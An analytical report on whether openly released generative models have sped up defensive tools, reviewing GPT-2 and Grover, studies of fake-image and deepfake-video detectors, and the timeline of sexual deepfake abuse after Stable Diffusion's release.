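# Do openly released generative models speed up defensive tools in practice?

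## What does the claim say, and what would count as evidence for it?

Generative AI models produce text, images, speech, video or computer code, and their developers release them in two main ways. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so anyone can download, run and modify it. A hosted model stays on the developer's servers. Users send it requests over the internet, and the developer can log the requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. Other arrangements fall in between, and *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes a spectrum from staged access to fully open systems. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that a developer cannot revoke copies of published weights and by default does not see what people do with them.

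Open release makes misuse easier, because someone who wants to clone a voice or make a sexual image of a classmate can run an open-weight model at home and train away its safeguards. Supporters reply that defenders get the same access and will use it to build protections. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes the current version of this argument for cybersecurity, which is that broad access lets more researchers audit systems and find vulnerabilities together. The paper leans towards the view that attackers benefit more, because an attacker needs to succeed only once while a defender must guard every route. It also cites an early poll in which most experts thought the balance may favour attackers, at least in the short term.

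### How to read a detector's score

Much of the evidence concerns detectors. A generator is a model that produces synthetic media, and a detector is a classifier that predicts whether a generator made an item. Developers usually train detectors on examples of real and generated material. An unseen generator is one whose output was not among those examples, which makes its output harder to detect.

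A detector gives each item a score and labels it fake if the score is above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but also flags more real items. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes missed equals the share of real items flagged. At an EER of 5%, the detector misses one fake in twenty and wrongly flags one real item in twenty. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) doesn't depend on a particular threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real item. AUROC is 50% for a detector that guesses and 100% for a perfect one.

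A detector can score well on either measure and still not be worth using, because fakes are often rare. Suppose that 1% of a million articles are machine-written, and that a detector misclassifies 5% of those and 5% of the genuine ones. It catches 9,500 of the 10,000 fakes but also flags 49,500 genuine articles, so more than four in five of its flags are wrong.

### GPT-2 and Grover

The claim that openness helps defenders came to AI from computer security, where researchers publish software flaws so that somebody will fix them. People began to dispute it publicly in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, and released only the smallest of its four versions. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the company worried about fake news, impersonation by email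 and automated abuse on social media. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. In the meantime it studied misuse with four partner organisations and worked on detection.

In May 2019, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI argued for releasing generative models as a means of defence. Their paper, *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, presented Grover, a model that writes complete news articles on request, including the headline and byline. Human raters found human-written propaganda more trustworthy after Grover rewrote it. The team then trained Grover as a detector on 5,000 Grover articles and 5,000 real ones. It told the two apart with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best other detectors.

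The explanation is that such models rank the possible next words by probability at each step. The software usually excludes the least likely words, called the tail, because using them tends to make the text incoherent. Human writers occasionally use improbable words, so a long article without any is suspicious. Zellers and colleagues suggested that Grover is best at detecting where its own tail begins. They concluded that "release of generators is critical", since otherwise there would be little recourse against an attack.

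Part of the gap between 92% and 73% comes from the size of the detectors. The winning detector had 1.5 billion parameters, while its rivals had at most 355 million. When detectors of roughly that smaller size faced the largest Grover generator, Grover still led by about nine points, with 79.5% against 70.1% for GPT-2 and 68.0% for BERT, a language model built for analysing text.

OpenAI's own results further weaken the claim. Its best detector used RoBERTa, a model that does not generate text and has a different architecture from GPT-2, and it recognised the full GPT-2's output with about 95% accuracy. RoBERTa also outperformed a GPT-2 detector of equal capacity, which Solaiman and colleagues called partly contrary to the Grover findings. Even a simple detector that counted words and word pairs reached 74% accuracy on the full model's unrestricted output, and 93% when sampling was limited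 to the forty most likely words at each step.

The RoBERTa detector needed samples of GPT-2's writing to learn from, and OpenAI had published a large set in May, six months before it published the full weights. A developer can publish samples, or let researchers collect them from a hosted service, without releasing the weights. But samples don't let defenders make variants of the model. When OpenAI retrained GPT-2 on Amazon reviews without updating the detector, the detector's accuracy fell to 76%. An abuser who has the weights can produce such variants at will, which makes it hard for a defender without the weights to prepare.

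Public detectors help both sides too. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes another test by the Grover team, which ran Grover's articles through the detector and kept only those it missed. These articles were harder to detect unless the team then trained the detector on many of them. Anyone who can download a detector can filter articles in the same way.

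Neither team had a detector that could work unattended. In August 2019 OpenAI estimated that a deployed system would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. Detection methods then reached the low to mid 90s. In November OpenAI released the full model, partly to help others detect its output, and said that 95% accuracy was too low for a detector to be used on its own.

The Grover team was also more careful with its weights than its slogan suggests. In *Why We Released Grover*, published in The Gradient, Rowan Zellers explained that the team had published the smaller models but checked the identity of every researcher who asked for the largest, which it had shared with more than 30 groups. He was sceptical of letting researchers query the model through an interface without seeing its weights, because he thought this would either fail to stop misuse or hamper work on defences. He added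 that the largest model had cost only about $35,000 to train, so a serious adversary could build a bigger one. The team later made every version public. But the result that started the argument came from the team's work on its own generator, and the first outside groups to follow it up needed only vetted access. The result shows that defenders gain from having a generator to study, but not that everybody must have it.

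### Three strengths of the claim

People who say that openness helps defence may mean any of three things.

The most modest version of the claim, and the easiest to support, is that open release leads to more defensive research. Kapoor and colleagues list studies that open models made possible, including a method for watermarking text, which means hiding a signal in it that software can later recognise. The same list includes an attack that researchers developed on open models and that also worked against closed ones, so a count of defensive papers means little without a count of offensive ones. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) counts both kinds of paper cited in 16 surveys of AI security. Eleven of the surveys cite more attack papers than defence papers, and in the most lopsided the ratio is 34 to one. These counts cover AI security as a whole and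 can't isolate the effect of open weights, but they are a reason not to assume that more research means more defence.

A stronger claim is that open release gets protection deployed sooner. Testing it means comparing the date people got the protection with the date they would have got it if the developer had offered the model only as a hosted service, and nobody can observe that second date.

The strongest claim is that defences arrive before abuse does. It concerns the order of two observable events, so a record of their dates can refute it. It does not follow from the claim about speed, because openness might bring a defence forward by a year and still leave people exposed to abuse for two years. A defence might also come first because few people wanted to abuse the model. GPT-2 may be an example, since by November 2019 OpenAI's monitoring had found discussion of misuse but no strong evidence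 of actual misuse.

### Four dates

Testing these claims against a particular release requires four dates: when the weights became public, when someone first documented abuse, when someone first published a defence, and when a defence came into use. The defence lag is the time from the first date to the last.

Weights can become public before the developer intends. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model in 2022, and that the weights leaked 12 days later. The first documented abuse gives only the latest possible date for the first actual abuse. OpenAI watched public forums for misuse of GPT-2 but acknowledged that it could not rule out work by states or sophisticated criminals. Missing early cases makes abuse look later than it was, which biases the evidence toward the claim that protection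 came first. A defensive tool counts as "in use" only if it has a user, such as a platform that scans uploads or a bank that screens calls, so a demonstration website does not qualify.

The gap between publishing a defence and using it deserves the most attention, because papers are easy to count but don't protect anyone by themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe discuss a 2019 fraud in which criminals used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. A detector that could recognise the imitation would have helped only if somebody had been running it on that call. Running one on calls in general might involve surveillance of private conversations, a great deal of computation and false alarms about ordinary people, so even a detector that works may never be deployed.

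GPT-2 illustrates the problem. OpenAI released the weights in stages between February and November 2019. The first published defences, OpenAI's simple detector and Grover, date from May, well before the full model, so defence was early if measured by publication. There is no comparable date for a defence in use. OpenAI thought its best detector needed to be combined with human judgement and data about accounts. Zellers and colleagues, who built Grover, could only recommend that platforms scan news articles as they already scanned videos, and they warned on their project page, *Grover* (2019), that performance might degrade in practice.

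### Compared with what?

Dates establish the order of events, but not whether openness caused any of them. An abuser or defender who cannot get one model may have another route to the same capability, so the evidence must show the marginal effect of open release. That effect is the difference open release makes compared with hosted release or with tools that already existed.

Kapoor and colleagues set out a way of working this out for the risks. Their framework, which borrows from threat modelling in computer security, has six steps:

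1. Identify the threat: who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Establish which defences already exist, from spam filters to criminal law, and how well they work.
4. Look for evidence that open models add risk beyond that, whether the comparison is with older tools or with a hosted model.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the added risk. Open models may themselves help at this point, and the paper gives Grover as an example.
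6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied the steps to two kinds of misuse and got opposite answers. For the automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, they judged the marginal risk in early 2024 to be low. They knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models, and attackers had long had automated tools. Hosted models offered limited protection, because a request to find flaws in code looks much the same whether it comes from a defender or an attacker. Defenders also had better access to their own systems and could use language models on them. In judging the risk low, they assumed that defenders would keep their access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically shift the balance.

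They found a considerable marginal risk for digitally altered intimate images. People had used photo-editing software and face-swapping programs to make such images for years, and one bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open image models went further because users could fine-tune them, or train them further on a small set of pictures, to depict a specific person. Once somebody had shared a fine-tuned model, people without any skill could use it. The models ran on a laptop or a phone, without the filters that a hosted service can impose. Plausible defences seemed hard to find, and the most promising ones targeted the distribution of the images and the fine-tuned models.

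Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of different misuses against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. The evidence has not improved much since. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most evaluations still do not compare open models systematically with existing tools and closed models, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the added risk as unclear.

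The framework has a weakness in its baseline. If a developer compares each new open model only with the last one, each increase in risk can look small while the total climbs. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) likens this to the frog in slowly heating water. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the practice as especially dangerous for open weights, since each release stays in circulation and becomes part of the next baseline. Kapoor and colleagues also state that their steps do not weigh the benefits of openness against its risks. The claim about defence concerns one of those benefits, so testing it means asking their fourth question about defenders too, namely what they could have built with a hosted model, a set of samples or a generator of their own.

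No controlled experiment can show whether open release speeds up defensive tools. Researchers can't give half the world the weights and the other half a hosted version, because copies of the weights would spread to the second group immediately. Developers also don't choose at random which models to open. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites research finding that open-weight models consistently trail the leading closed ones by 6 to 12 months, so comparing an open model with a hosted one often also means comparing older capabilities with newer ones.

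Several weaker comparisons are also possible. Laboratory tests can vary a defender's access and hold the rest constant. In one of the Grover experiments, a detector trained on only a few articles from the largest model stayed near 50% accuracy, and adding articles from a smaller Grover raised it to around 78%. This is good evidence that a related generator helps a defender, but it doesn't show what happens in deployment. Researchers can also trace whether a defence already in use was built with an open model, samples from a hosted one, or neither. Where hosted and open models of similar ability are both available, they can compare which ones defenders and abusers chose. To estimate what would have happened without the model, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) relies on historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review, which works better for frauds that banks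 have counted for decades than for harms that hardly existed before.

A staged release seems to be the closest thing to an experiment, because a closed period is followed by an open one. GPT-2's release did not separate the two periods cleanly, because others replicated the model while OpenAI was still withholding it. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done so, and two master's students at Brown University published their own version, partly to show that withholding the model was futile.

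## Do open image and video generators produce better deepfake detectors?

Open-weight generators have helped researchers build better detectors of fake images and video, and part of the improvement carries over to detecting output from hosted generators. The researchers may not have needed the weights, however, because a good supply of samples would have been enough for most of their experiments. Detectors also do much worse on material from social media than on research collections, which limits the protection they have provided so far.

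### Training a detector

Park and Owens (2024), in *Community Forensics*, trained a detector of generated images in a typical way:

1. Collect generated images from many generators.
2. Collect real images to set against them. Park and Owens used 2.7 million of each.
3. Start from a vision model that another team has already trained for general purposes, such as CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. Replace its last layer with one that outputs the probability that an image is generated.
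4. Alter the training images at random by compressing, resizing, cropping and rotating them, since images go through such changes as people share them online.
5. Run the images through the model and adjust its weights so that its outputs move closer to the correct labels.
6. Test the result on unseen generators.

The classifier will use any difference between the real and generated images, including differences unrelated to generation. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* that real images in training sets are mostly JPEG files and generated ones mostly PNG files, and many detectors come to rely on this. The researchers saved the same images in several formats and retested ten trained detectors. For one detector, NPR, AUROC changed by an average of 36 points when the real and generated images swapped formats. A high score is therefore weak evidence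 that a detector can recognize generated images if the test set has the same unrelated differences as the training set.

### What the weights add

A defender who has the weights can make as many labelled samples as the available hardware allows, on any subject and with any settings. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used three open-weight models to generate 1,626 videos of people speaking in public, which took about 440 GPU hours. They also used four hosted models through a paid platform that resells access. The providers rejected six of their requests, and the team left out all hosted videos of official statements because of the platform's restrictions.

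Samples from new generators are often scarce, partly because developers keep many models closed. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable and Adaptive Continual Learning Framework for AI-generated Image Detection*, give this scarcity as a reason for designing a detector that can learn to recognize a new generator's images from limited samples. The detector averaged 92.2% accuracy in a test with 27 generators arranged in order of release, so better training can make up for some of the scarcity.

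The weights also give access to a model's internals. Stable Diffusion and its relatives are latent diffusion models, which create a picture in compressed form and then use a decoder to turn it into pixels. A matching encoder does the reverse. A picture from such a model should come through encoding and decoding almost unchanged, whereas a photograph loses some detail. AEROBLADE, a detector that needs no training, uses the size of this loss as its score. Two other detectors, B-Free and DDA, train on fakes made by passing real photographs through a generator. Each fake closely resembles a real image in content, so the detector has fewer irrelevant differences to rely on. A hosted service that returns only finished pictures doesn't allow any of this.

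These methods don't work especially well on images from newer generators. When Xu and colleagues ran them on standard test sets, B-Free and DDA had average AUROCs of 96% and 97%. On eight sets of images from the latest generators, their averages were 67% and 79%, and AEROBLADE scored 66%. Detectors that don't use a generator's internals also scored lower on the newer images, but the best still reached 90%. Knowing the internals of one family of models doesn't seem to prepare a defender particularly well for the next.

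The last advantage of open models is legal. The platform through which Shykula and colleagues accessed the hosted models forbids customers from training or fine-tuning any model on their output. Researchers who use *DF26* may therefore train on its open-weight clips, but may only test on the others. A hosted developer could remove this contractual restriction by allowing people to train detectors on its output. The restriction also doesn't stop everyone in practice. Livernoche, Arodi and colleagues (2025), in *OpenFake*, published a training set that includes images from proprietary generators such as OpenAI's GPT Image 1 and Google's Imagen.

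### Thousands of generators

The best evidence that openness itself helps comes from the variety of models it creates. Park and Owens downloaded 4,763 image models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and generated about 400 images with each. A large share were adaptations of Stable Diffusion. They added other open models of many designs and 11 commercial ones, for a total of 4,803 generators.

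They then fixed the number of generated training images at 100,000 and varied only how many generators the images came from, between 3 and 3,333. They repeated the experiment with ten random selections for each number of generators. Detection improved steadily as the number of generators rose, and began to level off at about 1,000. It improved even for types of generator absent from training, such as models that work directly on pixels. In a related experiment, a detector trained on images from 1,000 randomly chosen models beat one trained on images from ten popular models, whatever the number of images.

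No hosted service could have supplied this material, because the variants exist only where people can modify the weights. But Park and Owens also say the thousands of open models make detection harder, so some of what openness gave defenders here only offsets a problem that openness caused. The clearer gain is in detecting images from commercial generators, which Park and Owens kept out of the training data. For these images, training on 19 models chosen for their different designs worked about as well as training on the thousands of variants, with fewer than half as many images. Combining the two sets worked better still. Researchers might therefore get a good part of the benefit from agreements with a few dozen developers.

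The finished detector correctly classified 89.2% of images in a test with 21 unseen generators. An earlier detector trained on eight generators scored 81.8%, although it also used a different type of network. Park and Owens warn against using such classifiers directly in the field because error rates are still too high for many critical uses, and a mistake might mean falsely accusing someone of faking a picture.

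Livernoche and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training one type of detector on three different collections and testing it on images that had circulated on social media around the 2025 Canadian election. They measured its F1 score, which is high only if a detector finds most of the fakes and is usually right when it flags something. The detector scored 0.86 after training on OpenFake's 963,000 recent fakes, but only 0.26 and 0.08 after training on two older collections. Recent samples made a large difference, but OpenFake includes fakes from both open and proprietary generators, so the result can't show which kind the detector needed.

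The team also asked 100 people to tell real photographs from fakes. They recognised 88% of the images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 as fake, but only 49% of those from the proprietary Imagen 3. Stable Diffusion 2.1 is a 2022 open-weight model that many training sets still rely on. A defender who trains a detector only on old open models is therefore using fakes that are easier to spot. But newer open-weight models were nearly as hard to spot as some proprietary ones. People recognised 69% of images from FLUX.1-dev and 68% of those from GPT Image 1.

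### Keeping up with new releases

Defenders know the existing generators but must also deal with new ones. Pellegrini, Cozzolino and colleagues (2025) reproduced this situation in *AI-GenBench*. They ordered 36 image generators by release date, from March 2017 to August 2024, and divided them into nine windows of four. At each step, they trained detectors on every generator up to that point and tested them on the next four. The best detector had an average AUROC of about 94% on these unseen generators.

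Detection performance fell most sharply when detectors trained on images from generators up to mid-2022 were tested on the first Stable Diffusion models. It had fallen less sharply a little earlier, with the forerunners of those models. Pellegrini and colleagues attribute both falls to changes in how the generators worked. The sharper fall would still have happened if Stable Diffusion had only been hosted, because its images would have been just as unfamiliar to detectors. Open release changed how many people could make such images without supervision and how easily researchers could collect samples. The team reports no comparable fall in the last window, which included the hosted DALL-E 3 alongside newer open-weight models. By then the detectors had been trained on Stable Diffusion's output, which probably helped.

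Retraining also takes little computing time. The most demanding detector went through all nine windows in 26 hours on one graphics card. *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (Pellegrini, Pandolfini and colleagues, 2025) reports that better training settings raised the average on unseen generators to 97.4%. The same study tested updating a detector with fewer and fewer samples of each generator as it ages. This took less than half the computation of retraining on the full history and lost about 0.9 points of AUROC.

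So the technical part of the defence lag could be a matter of days once samples are available. The test is easier than real life because its detector gets samples of every earlier generator, whether hosted or open. But it is also harder, because the last window runs from July 2023 to August 2024 and a real defender would not wait a year between updates.

### What carries over from open video models

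Video is harder. The *DF26* collection, which appeared in September 2026, contains 271 real clips and 2,420 generated ones. Each clip is silent, lasts five seconds and shows one person speaking. Shykula and colleagues used a language model to help describe each real clip, then had seven recent generators produce matching fakes from the descriptions. Some of the fakes from the open-weight models start from the first frame of the real clip instead.

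Shykula and colleagues tested nine published detectors, all trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. The detectors' AUROC ranged from 44% to 70%. One that had scored 94% on a 2025 collection of face swaps and animated faces scored 50% here. Two detectors that analyse changes between frames scored 22 to 23 points lower on the hosted generators than on the open-weight ones. Both scored below 50% on the hosted generators, so they tended to rate the fakes as more genuine than the real clips. The researchers caution that the hosted models may differ from the open-weight ones in ways other than access.

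People did little better. In 232 sessions, an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, recognised 52.6% of the fakes and 76.0% of the real clips. They recognised 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes from two older collections. Open-weight models were at least as convincing as hosted ones. When the generators worked from text alone, viewers recognised 43% to 52% of the fakes from each open-weight model and 47% to 77% from each hosted one. The most convincing clips came from the open-weight LTX 2.3 when it started from a real first frame. Viewers labelled 25% of these as fake, only slightly more often than they mislabelled genuine clips. Three of the detectors reached about 80% to 84% AUROC on the same clips, so software could detect traces that people missed.

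The team then retrained the best detector on clips from one open-weight generator at a time. It used only the clips of official statements for training, and tested on casual videos and studio interviews. These are the resulting AUROCs, in per cent, for the four hosted generators and for all seven generators together:

| Training data | Grok Imagine 1.0 | Kling 3.0 | Veo 3.1 | Wan 2.6 | All generators |
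|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | 66.5 | 71.0 | 76.6 | 88.3 | 76.0 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 96.8 | 69.9 | 95.6 | 93.1 | 82.3 |
| Wan 2.2 | 88.5 | 50.6 | 80.5 | 87.8 | 76.6 |
| LTX 2.3 | 74.7 | 65.5 | 73.0 | 74.3 | 72.3 |

Training a detector on fakes from Tencent's open-weight HunyuanVideo raised its score on fakes from Veo, Google's hosted model, from 76.6% to 95.6%. The training required little material, since *DF26* has only 71 real clips of official statements and one matching fake for each. At the reported speed of 12 minutes a clip, generating those fakes would take about 14 hours on one processor. This is the most direct evidence in the record that an open generator can help defenders against a closed one.

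The other rows show that the benefit is unreliable. Training on LTX made the detector worse than it had been with data from 2019. Training on Alibaba's open-weight Wan 2.2 didn't improve detection of Wan 2.6, its hosted successor, and reduced the score on Kling to chance. Even HunyuanVideo didn't help with Kling. All three retrained versions used the same real clips, so the differences between them must come mainly from the generators. A defender would have had trouble predicting which generator to train on, and would have needed samples from the hosted models to find out.

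The table doesn't show how well the detector would have done after training on Veo's own output, because the platform's terms prohibit that training. This is the comparison that would matter most. The experiment therefore shows only that open weights can sometimes replace samples a defender has no right to use, not that they are better for defenders than samples from the hosted model.

### Detectors that learn from no fakes

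Xu and colleagues question whether a detector needs training on generated images at all. They used vision-language models, which turn both pictures and sentences into lists of numbers and place a picture close to sentences that describe it. They subtracted the numbers for "a real image" from those for "an AI-generated image" to get a direction. The further a picture lies along that direction, the more likely it is to be fake.

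With PE-Core, a recent vision-language model, this alone averaged an AUROC of 95.7% over 24 test sets, compared with 94.0% for the best of 11 trained detectors. The full method, SaySee, uses many pairs of descriptions and corrects for the effects of image type and file format. With another model, MoE-ViE, it averaged 98.2% overall and 96.3% on the latest generators. A classifier built on the same vision model and trained on about 320,000 images from a set based on the open-weight Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 90.6% on the latest generators. It had learned to rely on features of an old generator that newer ones no longer share.

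SaySee still depends partly on generated images. Xu and colleagues used 5,000 of them to set the threshold. The same two sentences gave an AUROC of only 56% with a version of the older CLIP, and Xu and colleagues suggest that newer vision models may have seen more AI-generated images during their original training. But if the knowledge comes from pictures on the web, hosted generators also contribute to it, because people post their output there too.

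Open models that only analyse images may matter more for detection than open generators. Park and Owens built their detector on CLIP, and the best detector in *AI-GenBench* used DINOv2, another vision model with public weights. Neither model generates images. Similarly, OpenAI built its best GPT-2 detector on RoBERTa, which doesn't write text. Publishing the weights of models that only analyse images gives defenders a strong starting point without giving abusers a generator.

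### Results on real deepfakes

The main source of evidence from outside the laboratory is *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025), a collection from TrueMedia.org, a non-profit service to which people submitted suspicious media. It contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that circulated in 2024, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. The researchers checked each item against original sources and for visible or audible signs of manipulation, and discarded items whose authenticity they couldn't determine.

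They report that the AUROC of freely available detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on the detectors' original test sets. These are relative falls, so a detector that loses half of a nearly perfect score does no better than chance. The figure for video looks too high. In the paper's table, the average for the three video detectors fell from 93% to 55%, a drop of about 41%, though 55% is still close to chance. The collection is probably harder to classify than an ordinary feed, because people often submitted items that they couldn't judge themselves.

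Chandra and colleagues then trained the same detectors further on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest. The best video detector rose from 63% to 82%, and one image detector from 53% to 73%, although another image detector didn't improve. This training required only labelled fakes from circulation, not a generator's weights. Two video detectors had been about 21% less accurate on videos that appeared to come from diffusion models than on other videos, and the extra training reduced that gap to about 5%. Videos remained difficult if only some of the faces were fake, or if an object or background had been altered.

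The 22 commercial detectors in the study did better than the free ones, but none reached 90% accuracy. The best scored 78% on video and 82% on images. Chandra and colleagues estimated from the agreement between their own analysts that trained people can reach at least 90%. They also suspect that the companies' lead comes mainly from better training data, since a free video detector reached 75% after training on the collection.

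*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) cites two later studies that found a similar gap between benchmarks and practice. One audited commercial tools on real political deepfakes, and the other was a blinded test of public detection websites. The blinded test included Miyachi and Uys's own product and found that the tools missed many fakes.

Journalists and fact-checkers began using TrueMedia.org in April 2024, and the general public got access that September. Stability AI had released Stable Diffusion's weights in August 2022. Other services may have had users earlier, so the defence lag was at most about 20 months. Abuse was common during that time. Chandra and colleagues cite an industry estimate that people shared 500,000 deepfakes on social media in 2023, though many of these would have come from face-swapping tools older than Stable Diffusion. Detectors are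 of limited use against sexual deepfakes, since a picture can harm its subject even when everyone knows it is fake.

### Continual retraining

Some newer detectors are trained continuously to shorten the lag. Miyachi and Uys work for BitMind, which develops its detector through a permanent online contest. Some participants run generators and earn more when their fakes fool the current detectors. Others submit detectors, and the best one in each round wins the whole reward. New fakes enter the contest about every four hours. BitMind extends the winning detector, trains it further and deploys it.

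Miyachi and Uys tested three versions of the system on media from recent generators. Between the November 2025 and April 2026 versions, AUROC rose from 84.2% to 90.2% on images and from 86.4% to 93.6% on video, which included material from Sora 2 and Veo 3.1. The later versions had already been trained on output from these generators, and their designs may also have changed. The results therefore show how much performance a detector loses when it misses several months of updates, but they do not measure how well an updated detector performs on entirely new generators.

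Another BitMind test comes closer to that. The company ran the April version on fakes that participants made more than two months after that version was finished, and it flagged 92% of the images and 80% of the videos. The test included no real images or videos, so it didn't measure the false alarm rate. On *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, the April version had an AUROC of 91.5% for images, about level with the best commercial detector of 2024, and 82.2% for video. BitMind ran these tests on its own product, although it has published its testing software.

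Even a constantly updated detector has gaps where the contest lacks examples. In a test with 21 image generators, BitMind's detector was almost perfect on 18, but its AUROC was only 86% on one called Hourglass. Hourglass works directly on pixels, without the kind of decoder that latent diffusion models share. Miyachi and Uys think their detector relies partly on traces of that decoder, though it easily recognised a few other generators that lack one.

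It is unclear how much open weights contributed to the system. Its published images come from named open models and undisclosed sources, while its videos come mostly from the newest commercial generators. The contest would probably be less varied without open models, but it doesn't depend on them.

### How many flags are right

When fakes are rare, even an accurate detector can be wrong in most of its flags, as in the example of the million articles. In general, if a share *p* of all items is fake, and a detector catches a share *d* of the fakes and wrongly flags a share *f* of the real items, the share of correct flags is

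*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

In that example, 1% of items are fake, and the detector catches 95% of the fakes but also flags 5% of the real items, so about 16% of its flags are correct. For 90% of its flags to be correct, it would have to wrongly flag only about one real item in a thousand.

BitMind's figures show how far current systems are from this. When set to wrongly flag 1% of real items, its detector caught 58% of the fake images and 24% of the fake videos in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*. On a feed where 1% of items are fake, about 37% of its image flags and 19% of its video flags would be correct. On an easier research collection, the detector caught 96% of fake images at the same false alarm rate, but with 1% fakes, still only about half of its flags would be correct.

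A detector's flags are more often correct where fakes are common. Livernoche and colleagues examined some 2,000 images from social media posts about the Canadian election and found that 163, or about 8%, were deepfakes. At that rate, a detector that catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real images would be right in about 62% of its flags. The flags are more reliable still for a fact-checker who examines only suspicious items, because more of those items are fake. This favours using detectors to help people who already have a reason to doubt a picture, and counts against using them to remove posts automatically.

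All of these calculations assume that the people making fakes ignore the detector. If the detector is public, they can discard the fakes it catches, as the Grover team did with its articles, so its real detection rate will be lower than the measured one. Keeping the weights secret only partly helps. BitMind doesn't publish its detector's weights, but Miyachi and Uys tested it on images that other researchers had subtly altered to fool seven different detectors. Its AUROC fell from 97% on unaltered images to 82% with moderate changes and 70% with the strongest. To improve the detector, BitMind runs a contest that pays people to find fakes that get past it, and adds those fakes to the training data.

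## Did defences against sexual deepfakes arrive before the abuse?

The main new defences arrived after the abuse had begun. People were using a leaked copy of Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of celebrities five days before its official release in August 2022, and these defences followed between 16 months and almost four years later. Defences such as platform rules and software that recognises known images already existed, but they limit how pictures spread and do little about how many people make them.

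### From release to abuse

In April 2022, OpenAI launched DALL-E 2, a hosted model that could make near-photorealistic pictures from a written description. Stability AI released its own model, Stable Diffusion, more openly that August. According to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022), it first gave the model to just over a thousand researchers. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, which relies on a single news report, dates the model's leak and the first celebrity images made with it to 17 August. Willison's *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (2022) dates the public release to 22 August.

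Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes two safeguards. A licence made users responsible for ethical and legal use, and a classifier removed unwanted images, with settings that users could adjust. Neither was much of an obstacle, because a developer can hardly enforce a licence on people who run a model at home, and users could easily disable the classifier, as Baio (2022) noted in *Opening the Pandora's Box of AI Art* within days of the release.

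Two days after the release, Reddit banned three forums devoted to sexual images made with the model. Baio presumed that a rush of fake nudes of famous women had prompted the ban. The ban seems to have been the first protection to come into use, and Reddit could act quickly because it already had a rule against intimate images shared without consent. But the ban came a week after the first documented abuse, and it only closed places where people posted the pictures.

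DreamBooth, a method for teaching an image model to depict a particular person from a few photographs, came out in September. Early misuse had mostly targeted celebrities, but DreamBooth made anyone with pictures online a possible target. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes how communities devoted to non-consensual images formed within months, while other developers added simple interfaces and versions of the model retrained on pornography. It cites a count by Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, in which 34 providers of synthetic intimate images drew more than 24 million unique visitors in September 2023.

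Some of that traffic would have existed without Stable Diffusion, because "nudify" tools had been spreading since 2017. The evidence that open models added to the problem is stronger for images of child sexual abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material and has it removed, first saw AI-generated examples in spring 2023, according to its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making this material. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) describes the arrival of open diffusion models as a step-change because people without technical skill could now misuse them.

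### When protections came into use

The new protections dealt with training data, the sharing of models and the publication of images:

- **December 2023, 16 months after release.** LAION, the non-profit organisation behind Stable Diffusion's training data, took its datasets offline, as Fortune (2023) reported. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* had identified hundreds of known abuse images in them. A cleaned version appeared in August 2024, and 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’* (2024) put the number of confirmed instances in the original at more than 1,008. People still use models trained on the original.
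- **May 2025, 33 months.** Civitai, the most popular site for sharing models adapted to make sexual content, banned models designed to recreate real people. It acted after new regulations and pressure from payment companies. According to Kamachee and colleagues, users then saved more than 5,000 of the banned models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.
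- **May 2025, 33 months.** The US TAKE IT DOWN Act became law. It made it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones.
- **May 2026, 45 months.** The Act's duty on platforms took effect. They must now remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it depicts.

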